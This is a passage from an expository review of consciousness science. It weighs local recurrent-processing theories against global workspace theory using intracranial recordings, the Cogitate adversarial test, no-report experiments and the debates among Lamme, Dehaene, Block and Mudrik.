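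Global workspace theory also predicts selective losses, because without the colour area there is no information about colour to broadcast. The two theories differ more over damage to the frontal lobes. Antoine Del Cul, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) found that patients with prefrontal damage needed a longer delay between a digit and the mask to see the digit. This suggests that prefrontal cortex affects how easily people see a weak stimulus. But the patients still saw digits when the delay was long enough, as a local theorist would expect. A workspace theorist can attribute this to the surviving parts of the network.

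Neither stimulating nor damaging cortex can show that a local loop is sufficient for consciousness while the rest of the brain remains connected. Cutting those connections would recreate the problem of Cohen and Dennett's isolated colour area. It would be more practical to stimulate face cortex at different strengths while recording from the frontal lobes. If patients reliably saw faces without frontal ignition, and the electrodes covered enough of the frontal lobes to have detected it, it would be hard to maintain that frontal ignition is necessary.

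## 2023 to 2026: recordings from inside the brain and the first large adversarial test

A person who looks at a face for a second and a half normally sees it the whole time. Most experiments on consciousness examine only the first half-second or so, when the brain responds most strongly. Local theories predict that the pattern of activity in face cortex will last as long as the experience, while global workspace theorists expect a short burst in the frontal lobes each time the content of consciousness changes.

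Starting in 2023, researchers published tests of these predictions in which epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes looked at clearly visible pictures. Other researchers used such electrodes to compare brain responses to seen and unseen faces, and to look for local markers in touch and hearing.

### A stable pattern in fading activity

In *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics* (2023), Vishne, Gerber and colleagues showed ten patients pictures of faces, watches, other objects and animals for 300 to 1,500 milliseconds. The patients pressed a button when they saw an item of clothing. The researchers analysed only the pictures that required no response.

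By 800 to 900 milliseconds after a picture appeared, activity at the average electrode had fallen by about 82% from its peak, although the picture was still on the screen. Responses at individual electrodes also differed less clearly between categories. But a computer program that combined the signals from all the electrodes in ventral temporal cortex, the underside of the temporal lobe, could distinguish faces from watches almost perfectly.

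For example, suppose three sites respond with strengths of 10, 6 and 2 to a face and 2, 6 and 10 to a watch. If every response falls by 80%, the strengths become 2, 1.2 and 0.4 for the face and 0.4, 1.2 and 2 for the watch. The first site still responds more to the face and the third more to the watch, so a program that combines many sites can use these smaller differences to tell the two images apart.

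Vishne and colleagues scored the program by the chance that it would rank a random face trial above a random watch trial, so guessing would score 50%. Between 100 and 900 milliseconds, the score averaged 99.8% in ventral temporal cortex and 92.4% in occipital cortex. A program trained on the first burst of activity also worked on later activity, which means the pattern stayed much the same. In ventral temporal cortex, the information disappeared about 230 milliseconds after the longer pictures ended and about 450 milliseconds after the shortest ones.

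The program could also distinguish categories in prefrontal and parietal cortex, but less accurately and mostly between 150 and 600 milliseconds, however long the picture stayed on the screen. The smaller number of frontal electrodes probably doesn't explain the difference in duration, because when the researchers used equally few electrodes in visual cortex, the information there still lasted as long as the picture.

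These results support Malach's claim, which in 2021 rested on unpublished data, that the pattern in visual cortex survives when the activity weakens. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* reports that Broday-Dvir and others (2023) also found lasting information about pictures shown for 1.5 seconds in the visual cortex of 13 patients. But these experiments do not test the local theorists' claim that loops hold a content, because the picture kept driving signals up the hierarchy, and those signals could have maintained the pattern without any loops.

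### A test that both sides agreed on

In a much larger experiment, a consortium called Cogitate showed participants pictures for different lengths of time. This was the first of two experiments in an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. Dehaene represented global workspace theory, and Tononi and Koch represented integrated information theory. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (2023). Researchers who favoured neither theory collected and analysed the data.

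Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported results from 256 participants. Of these, 120 underwent functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow; 102 underwent magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head; and 34 were patients with implanted electrodes. For fMRI and MEG, the researchers refined their analysis on a third of the usable data and tested the predictions on the rest.

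Participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Each item faced forwards, left or right. In some blocks of trials, participants looked for one particular face and one particular object, so other faces and objects were relevant to the task, while letters and letter-like shapes were irrelevant. In the other blocks this was reversed. A separate experiment with a surprise memory test confirmed that people were conscious of the irrelevant items too.

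| Question | Integrated information theory predicted | Global workspace theory predicted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about the picture? | Mostly in posterior cortex, with prefrontal cortex adding nothing | In prefrontal cortex as well | Category in both; orientation reliably only in posterior cortex |
| How long does it last? | As long as the experience | Short prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and disappears | Category lasted in posterior cortex; prefrontal burst only when the picture appeared |
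| Which areas coordinate their activity? | Higher visual areas with V1 and V2, throughout the experience | Higher visual areas with prefrontal cortex, briefly | The planned measure supported neither; another measure found brief coordination in both cases |

The researchers trained a program to tell from brain recordings whether a person was seeing a face or an object when these were irrelevant to the task, then tested it when they were relevant. With electrodes in posterior cortex, the program was right more than 95% of the time for about as long as the picture was shown. With electrodes in prefrontal cortex, it was right about 70% of the time, and successful decoding was limited to roughly 200 to 400 milliseconds. The prefrontal information cannot simply reflect the task, because the program worked across both conditions.

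Orientation was a harder test for global workspace theory. The program identified which way a face pointed with about 95% accuracy using data from posterior electrodes when the researchers averaged groups of trials. Guessing would give 33%. The program found no reliable information about orientation in data from prefrontal electrodes. Depending on the analysis, the data were about five to nine times more probable if prefrontal cortex contained no such information than if it did. Accuracy with MEG data from prefrontal cortex was 35%, slightly above chance, but this signal may have leaked from posterior areas.

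The prefrontal electrodes also gave no information about which face or object people had seen. Vishne and colleagues had found a weak, brief trace of individual pictures there, so the two results conflict. The tasks may explain some of the difference, because Vishne's patients had to decide whether each picture showed clothing.

Global workspace theory failed most clearly in its prediction about the picture's disappearance. The workspace should have ignited again at that point, because people's experience changed from a picture to a blank screen. But none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted responses to both appearance and disappearance. The same analysis could detect that pattern, since it found it at ten electrodes in visual cortex. A less strict search found one prefrontal electrode that responded to both events, but about 150 milliseconds after each, earlier than predicted.

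A workspace theorist could reply that people paid little attention to the blank screen, which is plausible because it was not relevant to any task. But if people consciously saw the picture vanish, workspace theorists still have to explain how that content entered the workspace without a detectable burst. One of integrated information theory's main predictions also failed, because the higher visual areas did not stay synchronised with V1 and V2 throughout the experience.

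### What Cogitate shows about local recurrence

Cogitate did not set out to test Lamme's or Malach's theory. Ferrante and colleagues point out that recurrent processing theorists, like integrated information theorists, predict that posterior cortex contains the content of experience, and that local theorists may also predict that this content lasts as long as the experience. The results on category therefore support local theories about as much as they support integrated information theory.

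The support is weaker for other features. Information about identity lasted in posterior cortex for objects, letters and letter-like shapes, but not for faces. One analysis of the intracranial recordings found only weak information about a face's orientation, which faded after half a second. People presumably kept seeing which way the face was pointing, so local theorists, like supporters of integrated information theory, have to explain what sustained that part of the experience.

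Only 25 of the 657 posterior electrodes stayed active in proportion to the picture's duration. Of the 53 face-selective electrodes, eight showed this pattern, mostly in the lateral fusiform gyrus. The others responded mainly when the face appeared. These results are evidence against the idea that a whole face area must stay strongly active while someone sees a face. Seeing the face could still depend on a pattern spread over many weakly active sites, like the one Vishne found, or mostly on a small group of neurons.

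The experiment provides even less evidence about recurrence. Every picture was visible, so the recordings cannot show how conscious processing differs from unconscious processing. As in Vishne's study, the picture itself could have sustained the posterior activity. The search for synchrony between higher visual areas and V1 and V2 came closest to testing for loops, but the synchrony it found was brief and mostly reflected both sets of areas responding to the same picture.

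The missing synchrony is a problem for Lamme's theory if loops to early visual cortex must continue for as long as an experience lasts. But the theory doesn't require the particular rhythm tested, and the patients had only 12 electrodes in V1 and V2. The missing synchrony is less of a problem for Malach, who thinks loops within a higher area are enough for experience.

The first Cogitate experiment weakens the claim that the frontal lobes continuously hold everything a person sees, but it doesn't show that local loops produce the experience.

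### Faces with and without a report

To find out whether brain activity tracks experience, researchers also have to record it when people miss a stimulus. Stockart, Msheik and colleagues did this with faint faces in three experiments on the same 29 patients (*Cortical evidence accumulation for visual perception occurs irrespective of reports*, 2025).

In the first experiment, patients pressed a button as soon as they saw a face. Activity in visual cortex, the inferior frontal cortex and the anterior insula, a region folded beneath the frontal lobe, rose more steeply when patients responded faster. Researchers expect this pattern if the brain accumulates evidence until it has enough to decide that a face is present. They then trained a computer program to distinguish faces that patients reported from those they missed.

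In the second experiment, patients had to wait before responding. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review by many of the same researchers, reports that the program could still distinguish seen from missed faces in every region tested, including parietal and frontal cortex. The program was therefore not just detecting preparation for an immediate button press.

In the third experiment, patients did not report whether they saw the faces. The faces appeared at two intensities close to the threshold, and the researchers assumed that people would see the stronger ones more often. The program, which had learned only from reports in the first experiment, could distinguish strong from weak faces using activity in ventral visual cortex, but not in parietal or frontal cortex.

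This is good evidence that the activity in visual cortex does not depend on reporting. It is weaker evidence that the activity is the experience, because a stronger face should evoke a stronger response in visual cortex even if nobody sees it. The program had learned to tell seen faces from missed ones, but it may have done so by measuring the strength of the visual response, if patients saw a face more often when that response happened to be strong.

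A smaller study separates experience from stimulus strength more directly. According to the review, Baroni and others (2017) hid faces from five patients by flashing changing patterns at one eye. The patients said which of two intervals contained the face and how clearly they had seen it. Activity in the fusiform gyrus followed reported clarity more closely than the strength of the face stimulus. This activity is therefore unlikely to be a simple measure of the input, though a workspace theorist can still treat it as a prerequisite for experience.

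The missing frontal result is also less decisive than it looks, because a frontal signal could follow experience and still be hard to find in this test. Suppose people see 70% of strong faces and 30% of weak ones, and a program can tell seen from missed faces with 80% accuracy. If it labels a trial "strong" when it detects a seen face and "weak" otherwise, it will be right about the intensity 62% of the time. If it can tell seen from missed faces with only 60% accuracy, as might happen in an area with a weaker signal, it will be right about the intensity 54% of the time. People may also have paid less attention, and seen fewer faces, when they had no task.

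Coarse electrodes could also miss a signal. *Evidence accumulation relates to perceptual consciousness and monitoring* reports recordings from 368 probable single neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of one patient, who tried to detect weak vibrations. Some neurons responded more strongly to vibrations that the patient felt, and according to the review, responses also varied with intensity when no report was needed. The study tested a different sense in only one patient, but it shows why the absence of a signal at a large electrode does not prove that the neurons beneath it are not involved in experience. Michael Pereira, one of the researchers on the face study, told Université Grenoble Alpes that the role of the prefrontal cortex was still an open question.

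### Neurons that carry an unseen picture

Vanhoyland and others (2025) recorded from single neurons and small groups of neurons in the lateral occipital cortex of four patients, near where Fisch had found bursts of activity. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* reports that these neurons fired more strongly when patients saw a picture than when it was hidden by a mask or by another picture suddenly shown to the other eye.

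According to the review's text, researchers could decode the category of both seen and unseen pictures from the neurons, but according to its summary table, they could do so only when patients reported seeing the picture.

The difference matters for the simplest local theory, in which a person experiences whatever category the area represents. That theory is false if the neurons represented the category of pictures the person did not see.

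Vanhoyland's experiment on binocular rivalry makes this theory doubtful either way. Up to 1.5 seconds before patients reported a switch, firing in their lateral occipital cortex indicated which picture they would report seeing. People usually press a button much faster than this, so some of the information was probably there before the picture became visible. Hesse and Tsao had likewise found information about the suppressed picture in the face cortex of monkeys.

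The frontal lobes may contribute to the switch. In a 2018 study by Gelbard-Sagiv and others, neurons in the medial temporal lobe changed their firing more than a second before the percept changed, and neurons in two areas on the inner surface of the frontal lobes did so even earlier. This early activity looks more like a prerequisite for the new experience than the experience itself, because the patients were still reporting the other picture. Nobody has yet established whether the frontal signal comes before or after the one in lateral occipital cortex.

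### Touch and hearing

The clearest sign of local ignition so far comes from a study of touch. In *Conscious tactile perception entails distinct neural dynamics within somatosensory areas*, Albertini, Del Vecchio and colleagues (2025) stimulated a nerve in the arm at strengths around the threshold of feeling. They recorded from 30 patients, sometimes without asking for a report.

The best marker of whether patients felt a stimulus was a sustained response in the parietal operculum, a fold of cortex above the temporal lobe that contains the secondary somatosensory cortex. This response differed more between felt and unfelt stimuli than responses elsewhere did, and it did not depend on whether patients had to report what they felt. When stimuli were near the threshold for being felt, the response either occurred in full or did not occur.

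These are four of the features a local workspace should have: the right area, independence from report, a jump at the threshold and sustained activity. The scalp recordings of touch had suggested the first two, but the last two were much harder to establish from outside the head. Global workspace theory also predicts a jump in sensory cortex, so researchers would still have to show that this one can happen without ignition in the frontal lobes. According to the same review, intensity also affected activity in superior parietal, motor and premotor cortex, even without a report.

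The results for hearing are less clear-cut. In a 2025 study by Christison-Lagay and others, 31 patients listened for barely detectable sounds. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* reports that activity for unheard sounds stayed mostly within auditory cortex, while activity for heard sounds spread to the insula and to frontal and occipital areas. The auditory cortex also stayed active for heard sounds, whereas a comparable study of faces had not found such sustained activity in early visual areas.

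Workspace theorists would expect this spread of activity, and local theorists would expect the lasting activity in auditory cortex. Patients had to report what they heard, so the spread might come from remembering the sound or preparing an answer.

Surprisingly, the right middle frontal gyrus responded just 25 milliseconds after a sound that the patient went on to hear. This is too early to be the late broadcast of workspace theory, which follows selection in sensory cortex. It is also hard to fit into a theory on which hearing begins with recurrence in auditory cortex, because in the computer model of auditory awareness described earlier, the first feedforward input reached auditory cortex only at 47 milliseconds. The frontal response could be a fast alerting signal that makes the sound easier to hear. If so, it is a prerequisite for the experience and need not contain information about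 what the sound is.

An earlier case study bears more directly on the auditory awareness negativity. Dykstra and others (2016) recorded from one patient who listened for repeating tones among other tones. Between 100 and 200 milliseconds after a tone began, the voltage was more negative for heard tones than for missed ones over Heschl's gyrus, where sound first reaches the cortex, and over the inferior frontal cortex. This confirms that auditory cortex takes part at about the right time, but data from one patient cannot establish whether the frontal activity is necessary for awareness.

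### The frontal lobes and the thalamus

The most serious challenge to local theories would be frontal activity that tracks what people see and does not depend on report. Fang and others looked for such activity by showing patients faint striped patterns, in experiments that the review describes. Patients could not begin to prepare their answer until 650 milliseconds after the pattern appeared. *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex in the emergence of visual awareness* reports that, in the first experiment, prefrontal activity during this delay was stronger for seen than for missed patterns, whatever their contrast.

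In a second study of nine patients, responses in the lateral prefrontal cortex fell into two groups, one starting earlier than the other. Fang and others suggested that the early responses relate to consciousness and the late ones to what people do with the percept. This would help workspace theorists explain why so much frontal activity disappears when people have no task. But, as in Ye and Lyu's experiment, patients who answered after a delay still had to judge and remember what they had seen, so even the early responses may reflect judgment and memory.

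Their third study, from 2025, included the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with almost all of the cortex. In five patients, activity there differed between seen and missed patterns from about 200 milliseconds. The difference began earlier and was larger in the medial and intralaminar nuclei, which lie towards the middle of the thalamus, than in the ventral nuclei. Signals appeared to flow from the medial and intralaminar nuclei to the lateral prefrontal cortex, but not in the other direction. The researchers proposed that these nuclei act as a gate to consciousness.

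Kronemer and colleagues (2022), in *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks*, had already found a thalamic signal in seven patients who looked for faint faces. The review says the signal starts at about 250 milliseconds, and scalp recordings placed it between the visual awareness negativity and the P3b. If that order is right, the thalamic signal comes after the first difference in visual cortex. It could help sustain the visual loops or pass their content to the frontal lobes. A local theorist can accept the first role and treat the second as a consequence.

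Kronemer and colleagues also used fMRI to compare perceived and unperceived faces without relying on reports. They trained a program on eye measurements from trials with reports, then used it to infer what people had perceived on trials without reports. The fMRI experiments included 34 people who always reported and 65 who did both the report and no-report versions. They found that perceiving a face increased activity in visual cortex and the fusiform gyrus, but also in the thalamus, the frontal eye fields and the anterior insula. Changes followed in wider frontal and parietal networks, and most of the changes remained after the researchers excluded activity related to eye movements.

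These results make it hard to maintain that frontal activity always disappears without a report. They don't show that this activity contributes to the experience, because people may still have thought about the faces. The fMRI signal also changes over seconds, so it cannot separate an event at 200 milliseconds from a thought half a second later.

### What prefrontal decoding can show

In 2024 Block argued that researchers on both sides had read too much into whether they could decode a picture from prefrontal cortex. He wrote that such decoding shows "both too much and too little".

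This argument goes too far because a workspace theory does not need the frontal lobes to contain a copy of what people see. They could instead hold a pointer, a signal that selects a representation in visual cortex and makes it available. A program could then fail to detect a face's orientation from activity in prefrontal cortex even if that region was essential to seeing it.

Successful decoding is not enough to identify the experience of a picture, because it may pick up thoughts about the picture instead. If someone sees a face and thinks "a face", the experience and the thought carry the same information about category. No-report experiments reduce this problem but do not remove it.

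The first half of the argument reconciles workspace theory with some of Cogitate's results, in particular the failure to find information about orientation and identity in prefrontal cortex. But it does so by changing the prediction workspace theorists had agreed to, which was that this information would be there. It also doesn't explain the missing burst when the picture disappeared, because a pointer should change when the content does.

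The second half removes some of the evidence that workspace theorists had counted in their favour, such as the brief category information. A similar caution applies to local theories, because researchers can also decode unseen pictures from visual cortex during binocular rivalry.

### What the electrodes miss

Electrodes inside the skull improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of ten to a hundred over scalp recordings. But surgeons place the electrodes where they suspect seizures begin. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* notes that the occipital and parietal lobes often have few electrodes, which is a particular problem for theories about recurrent processing in the visual system.

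The missing prefrontal responses therefore deserve more weight than the missing synchrony with V1. Suppose one site in 200 produces a predicted signal and electrodes are placed at random. Cogitate's 655 prefrontal electrodes would then have about a 4% chance of missing every such site, while its 12 electrodes in V1 and V2 would have about a 94% chance. Real electrodes are not placed at random, and neighbouring ones often record similar activity, so the 4% figure is too low, but not by enough to reverse the comparison.

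Most of these electrodes also average the activity of many neurons across a few millimetres of cortex. If neighbouring prefrontal neurons respond to different faces, their average may not reveal which face someone sees. Vishne and colleagues add that the frontal lobes might hold information in slower rhythms or in temporary changes to synapses, neither of which their measure would detect.

Seizures can contaminate the recordings, and years of epilepsy may reorganise patients' brains so that they differ from other people's. Researchers try to reduce these problems by removing abnormal activity from the recordings and checking that a result appears in patients whose seizures begin in different parts of the brain. That check is easier with the 30 patients in the touch experiment than with the five whose thalamus Fang and others studied.

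Recordings from animals can fill some of the gaps, because researchers can choose the brain areas and record from many single neurons. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. However, animals cannot describe what they see, and monkeys usually need long training with rewards. This training may change how their brains respond to the stimuli.

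## 2021 to 2026: whether a second stage must follow the local one

When people no longer have to report a stimulus, the P3b disappears but the early response in sensory cortex remains. Since 2021, three experiments have found another signal that also remains, beginning about 250 to 320 milliseconds after the stimulus. Local recurrence is not enough for experience if people experience nothing until this signal occurs. But if the experience has already begun by then, a local theorist can treat the signal as another of its consequences.

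### Sounds with two possible outcomes

In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) looked for the moment when the brain's response to a faint sound splits into two outcomes. Twenty people listened to continuous noise that sometimes contained a 200-millisecond vowel, at one of five intensities around the threshold of hearing. In an active session they named the vowel and rated how clearly they had heard it. In a passive session on another day, they heard the same sounds but did unrelated tasks, such as answering quiz questions.

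As with Fisch's bursts, the variability across trials can distinguish a jump from a smooth increase, but the average cannot. Suppose activity averages 10 units when people hear the vowel and 0 when they don't, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. At an intensity where people hear half of the vowels, the mixture of heard and unheard trials has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.4. A response that grew smoothly with intensity could also average 5 there, but its standard deviation would still be 2. For much louder or fainter vowels, nearly all trials have the same outcome, so the mixture's standard deviation falls back towards 2. A peak in variability near the threshold is therefore a sign of a split, or bifurcation.

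In the active session, activity in the first 200 milliseconds or so increased with intensity, but its variability did not peak near the threshold. From about 250 to 700 milliseconds, variability did peak there, and a model with two outcomes fitted the recordings better than a model with one smoothly growing response. People's ratings also fell into two groups, one near zero and the other in the upper half of the scale. The researchers used the two-outcome model to sort trials by brain activity, without using people's reports. Given one heard and one unheard trial, the model would rank the heard one higher more than 75% of the time.

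The P300 disappeared in the passive session, but other late activity continued until about 700 milliseconds, with a different distribution over the scalp. This activity also varied most at intermediate intensities, though these were slightly louder than in the active session, as expected if people were paying less attention. When occasionally asked what was on their minds, people answered "the sound" 19% of the time. Activity from 250 to 700 milliseconds after the last vowel helped predict whether they gave this answer. Loudness could explain some of this, since people gave the answer more often after louder vowels, although Sergent and colleagues describe the prediction as holding for the same sound. Seven other people who did only the passive session showed the same pattern, so it was not carried over from the active task.

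Sergent and colleagues suggest revising global workspace theory to fit these results. They propose that a broad network, which they call a "global playground", first shares a content and holds it for several hundred milliseconds without any particular purpose. If the person has a task, areas that handle decisions and movements also become active, and the playground becomes a full workspace. The estimated sources of the signals are consistent with this proposal. Temporal and inferior frontal areas seemed active in both sessions, but the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, was active only when people had to respond. Sergent and colleagues attribute the activity before 200 milliseconds to local loops and call it "preconscious".

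However, they acknowledge that the frontal activity in the passive session may be a source estimation error, and that all of the late activity may have come from the temporal lobes. In that case, the experiment would have found something very like local ignition, a lasting jump in activity near auditory cortex that does not depend on a report. Malach could accept this result almost unchanged. Lamme would find it harder to accept because he expects experience to begin with the earlier loops. The auditory awareness negativity also peaks at around 180 milliseconds on average, before the split.

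But an early split would be hard to detect from the scalp. Suppose the voltage at one electrode jumps by 1.5 microvolts on half of the trials, while random fluctuations have a standard deviation of 10 microvolts. The jump would raise the overall standard deviation only to about 10.03. Sergent and colleagues reduced this problem by combining 64 electrodes, but the absence of an early peak is still weaker evidence than the late peak they found.

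### A signal over the front of the head

*Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing* (Cohen, Dembski and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar signal in vision, from an experiment that varied the delay between a face and its mask. This was the experiment in which the visual awareness negativity did not clearly follow people's reports. Each face appeared for about 8 milliseconds, and the mask began 17 to 83 milliseconds after the face did. In one condition, people said after every trial whether they had seen a face. In the other, they ignored the faces and pressed a button whenever a green ring appeared in the same place.

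Between 250 and 290 milliseconds, Cohen and colleagues found a negative voltage over the front and centre of the head, which they call the N2. The table compares how it changed in the no-report condition with how often people had seen the faces in the report condition:

| Increase in delay | Faces seen | Visual awareness negativity | Fronto-central negativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 to 33 ms | 1% to 4% | Increased | No reliable change |
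| 33 to 50 ms | 4% to 58% | Increased | Increased |
| 50 to 67 ms | 58% to 89% | No reliable change | Increased |
| 67 to 83 ms | 89% to 95% | No reliable change | No reliable change |

The fronto-central signal changed only where people's ability to see the faces changed sharply. The researchers chose the signal's time window and electrodes using data from 15 people, then confirmed the pattern in 25 others, so the pattern is unlikely to result from searching through the data.

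The comparison assumes that people saw the faces equally often in both conditions. In the report condition, where the researchers knew what people had seen, the fronto-central signal did not follow visibility at all. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the P3b overlapped with this signal and hid the pattern. When they split all 40 participants by the size of their P3b, the pattern was somewhat clearer in the half with the smaller P3b. This explanation is reasonable, but they thought of the analysis only after seeing the results. They also looked for the peak in variability that Sergent had found, and saw hints of one between 250 and 350 milliseconds in the no-report condition but none in the report condition.

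Cohen and colleagues could not locate the source of the signal, but they suggest that it may come from the parietal lobes, or from exchanges between visual areas and frontal and parietal ones. A parietal source would not settle the dispute, because workspace theorists could call it a parietal workspace, while some local theorists could count it as part of the posterior cortex, where they already locate experience.

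It is also unclear whether the experiment found two stages or two parts of one. Cohen and colleagues measured the visual awareness negativity from 140 to 200 milliseconds, but in other studies it typically lasts until about 290 milliseconds, a period that would include their fronto-central signal. They acknowledge that some researchers might count both signals as the same negativity, though the later one lies further forward than the negativity usually does.

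### Faces behind a video game

The second Cogitate experiment used a video game to distract people from pictures in plain view. The results so far come from *Two stages of processing for visual awareness* (Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract presented as a poster in March and again in May. These results are provisional, because an abstract leaves out many of the details needed to judge an experiment.

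While people played the game, faces and objects occasionally appeared in the background for 500 milliseconds. On a third of trials, the game paused as the picture disappeared, and people said whether they had seen one. The researchers trained a computer program, or classifier, to tell from brain activity whether people had reported seeing the picture. They then used it to label the remaining trials, when people weren't asked.

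On trials with a question, the visual awareness negativity appeared at about 220 to 270 milliseconds. A fronto-central negativity followed at about 320 to 550 milliseconds, together with a positive voltage over both sides of the back of the head. The P3b did not appear until 800 to 1,000 milliseconds, 300 to 500 milliseconds after the question. On trials without a question, the earlier signals appeared but the P3b did not. This is good evidence that the P3b reflects answering the question, because it appeared only after a question.

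The fronto-central signal is harder to interpret because the classifier may have helped to produce the result. If a classifier labelled a trial "seen" whenever the voltage at the front of the head was unusually negative at 400 milliseconds, the "seen" trials would show a fronto-central negativity even if nobody had seen anything. A real classifier combines many signals, but the same problem applies to each of them. Researchers could check for this by training a classifier without the fronto-central signal and testing whether that signal still differs between trials with different labels.

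The trials without a question also did not entirely remove the need to report. Players could not know whether the game was about to pause until the picture disappeared, so anyone who noticed a face had a reason to remember it for half a second in case a question came. Most of the fronto-central signal falls within that half second. In Cohen's masking experiment, by contrast, people in the no-report condition had no reason to expect questions about the faces.

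The two signals share a name but may not have the same source. Cohen's began at about 250 milliseconds and lasted less than 100, while the signal in the video game began later and lasted more than 200. Distraction may slow the brain's response, and showing a picture for longer may prolong it, which could explain these differences. But the timing of the video game signal is closer to that of the frontal and central difference at 300 to 500 milliseconds in Cohen's 2020 experiment with line drawings.

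Pitts and colleagues suggest that the fronto-central signal may mark a second stage necessary for awareness, but the evidence does not yet show that this stage is necessary. If every picture that people see also attracts a little attention, a signal of that attention would follow every experience without contributing to it. To find out, researchers would have to prevent the second signal while leaving the first intact. Even then, if people denied seeing anything, Lamme could say that they had lost access to the experience rather than the experience itself.

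### Two conditions for one consciousness

Mudrik and colleagues, including Pitts, argue that this way of describing the problem has held the field back. They hold that an experience requires both a suitable phenomenal format and access. If so, Lamme's theory and global workspace theory each describe only one of the two conditions.

Mudrik and colleagues compare the dispute to an older one about colour vision. One theory explained colour by three kinds of receptor, and another by pairs of opposing colours, such as red and green. Both turned out to be right, because they described different stages of the same process. Similarly, Lamme's local loops might organise a face into something that could be experienced, while global broadcasting gives other systems access to it. They therefore think that experiments should compare Lamme's theory with other theories of content, such as integrated information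 theory, and global workspace theory with other theories of access, such as higher-order theories.

The conditions might occur one after the other, as the visual and fronto-central negativities suggest. They might also reinforce each other. A pattern in visual cortex could attract attention as it becomes clearer, and that attention could make it clearer still. In that case, researchers would not find a clean boundary between a stage for content and a stage for access.

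This proposal explains why both early and late signals often accompany perception, and it avoids positing experiences that the person is not aware of. But it depends heavily on how much influence counts as access. Mudrik and colleagues require only a minimal influence on thought or behaviour, and they leave open which systems must have access. Suppose the pneumatic drill in Block's example made you raise your voice an hour before you noticed it at noon. By the loosest standard, you may have been conscious of the drill all along, as Block says. If access instead requires lasting activity across the frontal and parietal lobes, you became conscious of it only at noon, and the proposal is very close to global workspace theory.

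In an intact brain, a loop in visual cortex sends signals to many other areas, so it will nearly always influence something. If any influence counts as access, Mudrik and colleagues would agree with Lamme about most ordinary cases and disagree mainly about cases like Cohen and Dennett's isolated colour area. To keep their proposal distinct from both theories, they need to specify a kind of access that requires more than just some influence but less than a global broadcast. The fronto-central signal could reflect such access, but nobody has yet shown what it does.

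### What Lamme and Block can reply

Lamme gave the core of his reply in a 2022 public debate, which Mudrik, Boly and colleagues published in 2025 in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*. He repeated that wider recurrence may be needed only for access and report. He could therefore accept that a fronto-central signal follows the visual negativity whenever people can say what they saw, and treat that signal as a sign of access to the experience.

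Lamme also conceded that the debate becomes "almost a matter of taste" because each side uses a different criterion for consciousness. He thinks we should instead ask which theory explains more about what seeing is like. We see an object's colour, shape and motion together, and we see surfaces and shapes that go beyond what reaches the eye. We also keep seeing an illusion after we learn that it is one. Lamme argues that local loops explain all of this, whereas if everything joined in one global ignition, knowing about an illusion should help us overcome it.

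Dehaene replied that a theory of consciousness only has to explain what makes some of the brain's visual organisation conscious, not how the brain organises what we see. This seems right, since the brain might build the whole scene before the person experiences any of it. The argument from illusions is also weaker than Lamme suggests, because a workspace can send information from visual cortex to the systems that hold our beliefs without letting those beliefs change what we see. Still, a theory that explained both the organisation and the experience would have an advantage over one that explained only when people can report.

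Melanie Boly, who spoke for integrated information theory, took a position between Lamme's and Dehaene's on inattentional blindness. She thought people might experience some simple features of an unnoticed stimulus without experiencing what kind of thing it is. Lamme again argued that science can overrule appearances, this time citing quantum physics. Stephen Fleming, a higher-order theorist, answered that a counterintuitive theory of consciousness may explain something other than the experience we set out to explain. Fleming's worry is fair, but it doesn't imply that people are always right about what they experienced a moment ago.

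Block can object that Mudrik, Faivre, Pitts and Schurger settle an empirical question by definition. Calling a content "potentially phenomenal" until something accesses it assumes that phenomenal and access consciousness never occur separately in the brain. But Mudrik and colleagues can answer that Block is making an assumption too, because no behavior can distinguish an experience without any access from unconscious processing.

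The disagreement about how much people see may be smaller. Mudrik and colleagues hold that experience cannot exceed access but can exceed report, since memory and language limit what people can say. They suggest that researchers take seriously a viewer's claim to have had a rich experience of a whole array, even if she can name only a few items. Block could accept much of this and still insist that the viewer's experience does not consist in her access to it.

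### Five ways to relate local loops to a workspace

Local and global theories need not compete, and two older or broader proposals relate them in other ways. Baars and colleagues treat local loops as places where a global broadcast can begin. Biyu He's *Towards a pluralistic neurobiological understanding of consciousness* (2023) argues that the brain activity behind an experience depends on the situation. In the table, the findings that would refute the first two views are those Lamme and Dehaene named in the debate. The findings that would refute the other three follow from what each proposal claims.

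| How the two relate | Who holds this | What local loops do | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are rivals | Lamme | Produce the experience | The loops run without an experience, although nothing interferes with access or report |
| The local stage is a precursor | Dehaene | Prepare a content for broadcast | People experience two incompatible contents at the same moment |
| Both are necessary | Mudrik and colleagues | Provide the content | People have an experience without access |
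| Local loops are parts of the workspace | Baars and colleagues | Start a broadcast from the area that handles the content | People have an experience without signals spreading from its source |
| It depends on the situation | Biyu He | Suffice for some percepts but not others | The same activity, in the same place and at the same time, accompanies every kind of percept |

Lamme would count recurrence without experience against his theory only if inattention and memory failure had been ruled out. This excludes the most important cases, because workspace theorists expect local recurrence without experience mainly when attention is elsewhere. Lamme also said that experience without any recurrence, for example with feedback connections blocked, would be a problem for his theory. That result would be clearer, but it would also count against the usual neural version of global workspace theory,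 in which ignition depends on feedback.

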